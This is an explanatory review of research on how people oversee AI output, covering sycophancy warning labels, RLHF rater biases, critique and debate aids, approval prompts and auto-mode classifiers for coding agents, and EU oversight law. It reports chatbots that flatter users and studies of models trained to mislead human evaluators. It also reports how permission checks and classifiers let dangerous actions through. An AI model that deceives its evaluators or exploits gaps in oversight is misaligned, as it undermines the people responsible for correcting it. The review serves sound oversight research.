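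A large experiment suggests that mild notices have little effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested banners with 2,610 people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot (one that tends to flatter users and agree with them). The banner stayed above the conversation throughout. A banner that only disclosed that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of it.

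Two stronger banners warned about the chatbot's sycophancy, and one also described its possible effects. People who saw either banner rated the chatbot as less objective but felt just as understood and cared for by it, and the banners had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The banners warned about flattery, not factual errors, so a specific warning about mistakes might work differently.

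The evidence on warnings about mistakes is mixed. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, an experiment by Metzger and colleagues found that written disclaimers about an AI's limits can reduce excessive trust. Li and Aral found that explaining how AI Overviews work, including their limits, did not change trust on average.

The review by Blanchard and colleagues lists three studies that included general warnings or disclaimers. One compared medical students who saw the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice with others who did not. The review classes all three as studies of reliance, not verification, so they offer little evidence on whether such notices lead people to check answers.

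## People whose job is to review AI output

Some people check AI output as part of their job. Raters compare AI answers so that developers can train systems on the raters' choices. Programmers review AI-written code, clinicians review suggested diagnoses, and people who use AI agents approve or refuse the actions those agents propose.

The pace of this work varies widely. Raters in a Google DeepMind experiment judged about 25 statements an hour (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). OpenAI contractors in another study typically took 50 minutes to review one piece of code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). A programmer using a coding agent may face hundreds of approval prompts a day.

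Repetition changes how the rule p × r × L > c works out for reviewers. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer sees 200 a day. Reading each one for 15 seconds takes 50 minutes a day and turns up a dangerous command about once a working week. After several days of harmless commands, the programmer feels that p is close to zero. The loss L often falls on someone else. A rater loses nothing by preferring a wrong answer, although training can spread the mistake to millions of users. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient, but may also have to answer for it.

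### How raters' preferences shape AI systems

Many developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict which one the raters will choose. They then train the AI system to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a rater compares a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one, and picks the polished one unless a check exposes its error. If the rater checks with probability q, and a check exposes the error with probability r, the rater picks the wrong answer with probability 1 − q × r. When q is 0.4 and r is 0.8, that happens 68% of the time. Training on such comparisons rewards polish over accuracy when q × r is below one half.

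Raters seem to reward confident wording. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, and they gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preferences. The study found early signs that RLHF makes answers more assertive.

The evidence on length is harder to interpret. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several human preference datasets in which raters tended to choose the longer answer. The tendency can be slight. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a small skew like this.

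Longer answers may also be better. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was the higher-quality one 99.3% of the time. The raters chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, so they can't have been judging by length alone, or they would almost always have been right. In a follow-up, 12 of the raters made 300 new comparisons in which the weaker answer was the longer one. This still can't fully separate length from quality, because lengthening an answer can also add useful analysis.

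*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared the answers AI systems gave to written clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were longer but tended to score worse on safety. When the case descriptions were longer, answers were inaccurate or harmful much more often, but the AI systems rarely became more cautious.

#### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, tested how well people could judge AI answers about long stories or AI-written programs in three to ten minutes. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the AI systems were better at convincing people they were right but no better at the tasks.

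*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the AI could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not see the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. With these faults fixed and a newer AI model used, training raised accuracy on the story questions from 49% to 72%.

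The re-examination covered only one version of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people. Its team still thinks RLHF can give AI systems an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training does so, because its AI had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

### Written critiques

Another AI system can help reviewers by pointing out possible errors. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Each comment quotes a piece of the code and describes a possible problem. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code.

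The reviewers came from the group of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers and typically had five years' experience with the programming language. Some reviewed the code without CriticGPT's help. Others started with its comments in the review form and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did alone. Contractors who used it wrote more complete reviews than they did alone, and their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's. CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults far more often than people did, and contractors working with it fell in between. They deleted many of its comments but seldom added new ones, perhaps because CriticGPT had left little to find or because a ready-made list made the review feel finished.

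The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers did so 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critiques' effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. About three-quarters of the reported problems did not lead to a much lower rating.

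### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI system's analysis help raters. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict on whether a sentence was accurate. The team ran it many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as the fact-checker's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The team therefore tested whether the AI could help people with these harder sentences, using a separate group of raters for each version of the help.

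Search results and quotations alone worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reported overall accuracy was 73.3% with the evidence and 69.3% without help, although calculating the latter from the separate figures gives a result closer to 67%.

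Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did clearly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and raters given the evidence decided the rest, accuracy across the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

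In a later round with the same pool of raters, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the harder sentences, and the full analysis with a verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate. Individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% across the whole set. Practice had probably made the raters better at finding evidence themselves.

### Two systems arguing opposite sides

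In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Supporters hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that is assigned to argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Participants could question the AI systems over three rounds, and each claim took about 11 minutes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again.

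| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A format can also lead people to abandon a right answer. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people with mainstream views switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among the sceptics, this rate did not clearly differ between the two formats.

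The newer result is less certain than its 16-point gain suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate, which leaves a margin of error of about ten points on the final 57.6%, so people may have done little better after the debate than if they had guessed between two statements. Combining their judgements may help. When Carro and colleagues formed small groups and gave more weight to confident members' votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy.

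A single adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to outperform, because its recommendation carries no information. In a harder test by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*, 192 participants talked to a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was usually right. Some first read its arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

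Jain and colleagues also tried showing raters two opposing AI analyses. This avoided the harm that a single analysis did when the AI was wrong, but it also removed the benefit when the AI was right, and raters did about as well as they did without help. This debate format may be most useful when an AI system is often wrong and a mistake would be serious enough to justify several minutes of reading.

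### Training AI to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to change the answer itself. In a prover-verifier game, one AI system (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker one (the verifier) can reliably check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

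The 2024 experiment found a conflict between solving problems well and writing solutions that are easy to check, so a system that must do both may lose some accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. In its tests, this removed the loss of accuracy.

Rewriting risks producing a clear explanation that doesn't match the original solution and so isn't useful. The 2026 method therefore trains the rewriting model to be faithful as well as clear. But another AI system checks the explanations during training. A person may get tired, skip a step or misjudge one that the AI verifier handles easily, so explanations that work for the verifier may not work for people.

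### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

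The decline suggests that repetition makes people less attentive, although testers who reached 50 prompts so soon may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic was also testing its own product in support of a change it wanted to make. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that such prompts probably provide little protection in practice.

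In the same company's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Plans are easier to understand than strings of commands, and they appear less often. People also have preferences about how to do a task, so many of these rejections probably had nothing to do with danger.

About 62% of users had already turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

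Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as an option, and in August it became the default for new sessions on several plans. A separate AI classifier examines risky types of action and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

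Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. In an earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Its figures don't show whether people look more carefully at the few prompts that remain.

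### Code review when AI writes most of the code

Reviewers can also fall behind because AI produces more than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

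The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

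Although the share of pull requests that received a human comment fell, the number rose. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, about 390 received a human comment. By the end, there were 3,100 pull requests for every original 1,000, and about 650 of them received one. The number without a human comment quadrupled, from about 610 to 2,450. Some reviewers who approved without commenting may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

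The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is reasonable evidence that thinner human review did not let through many more serious, obvious failures. But it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they often fix a bug with new code instead. Slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, may not lead to a reversal for years, if ever.

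Other figures are inconclusive. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have repaired old bugs or new ones that AI introduced. He and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers could not tell whether a fix touched the code that AI had changed. Automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

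### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Article also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

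These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since passed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the final version moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Ordinary search summaries and coding assistants generally fall outside both groups.

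Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the AI's analysis could be misleading and its verdict wrong. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did worse than unassisted raters, but raters who saw only the evidence did not.
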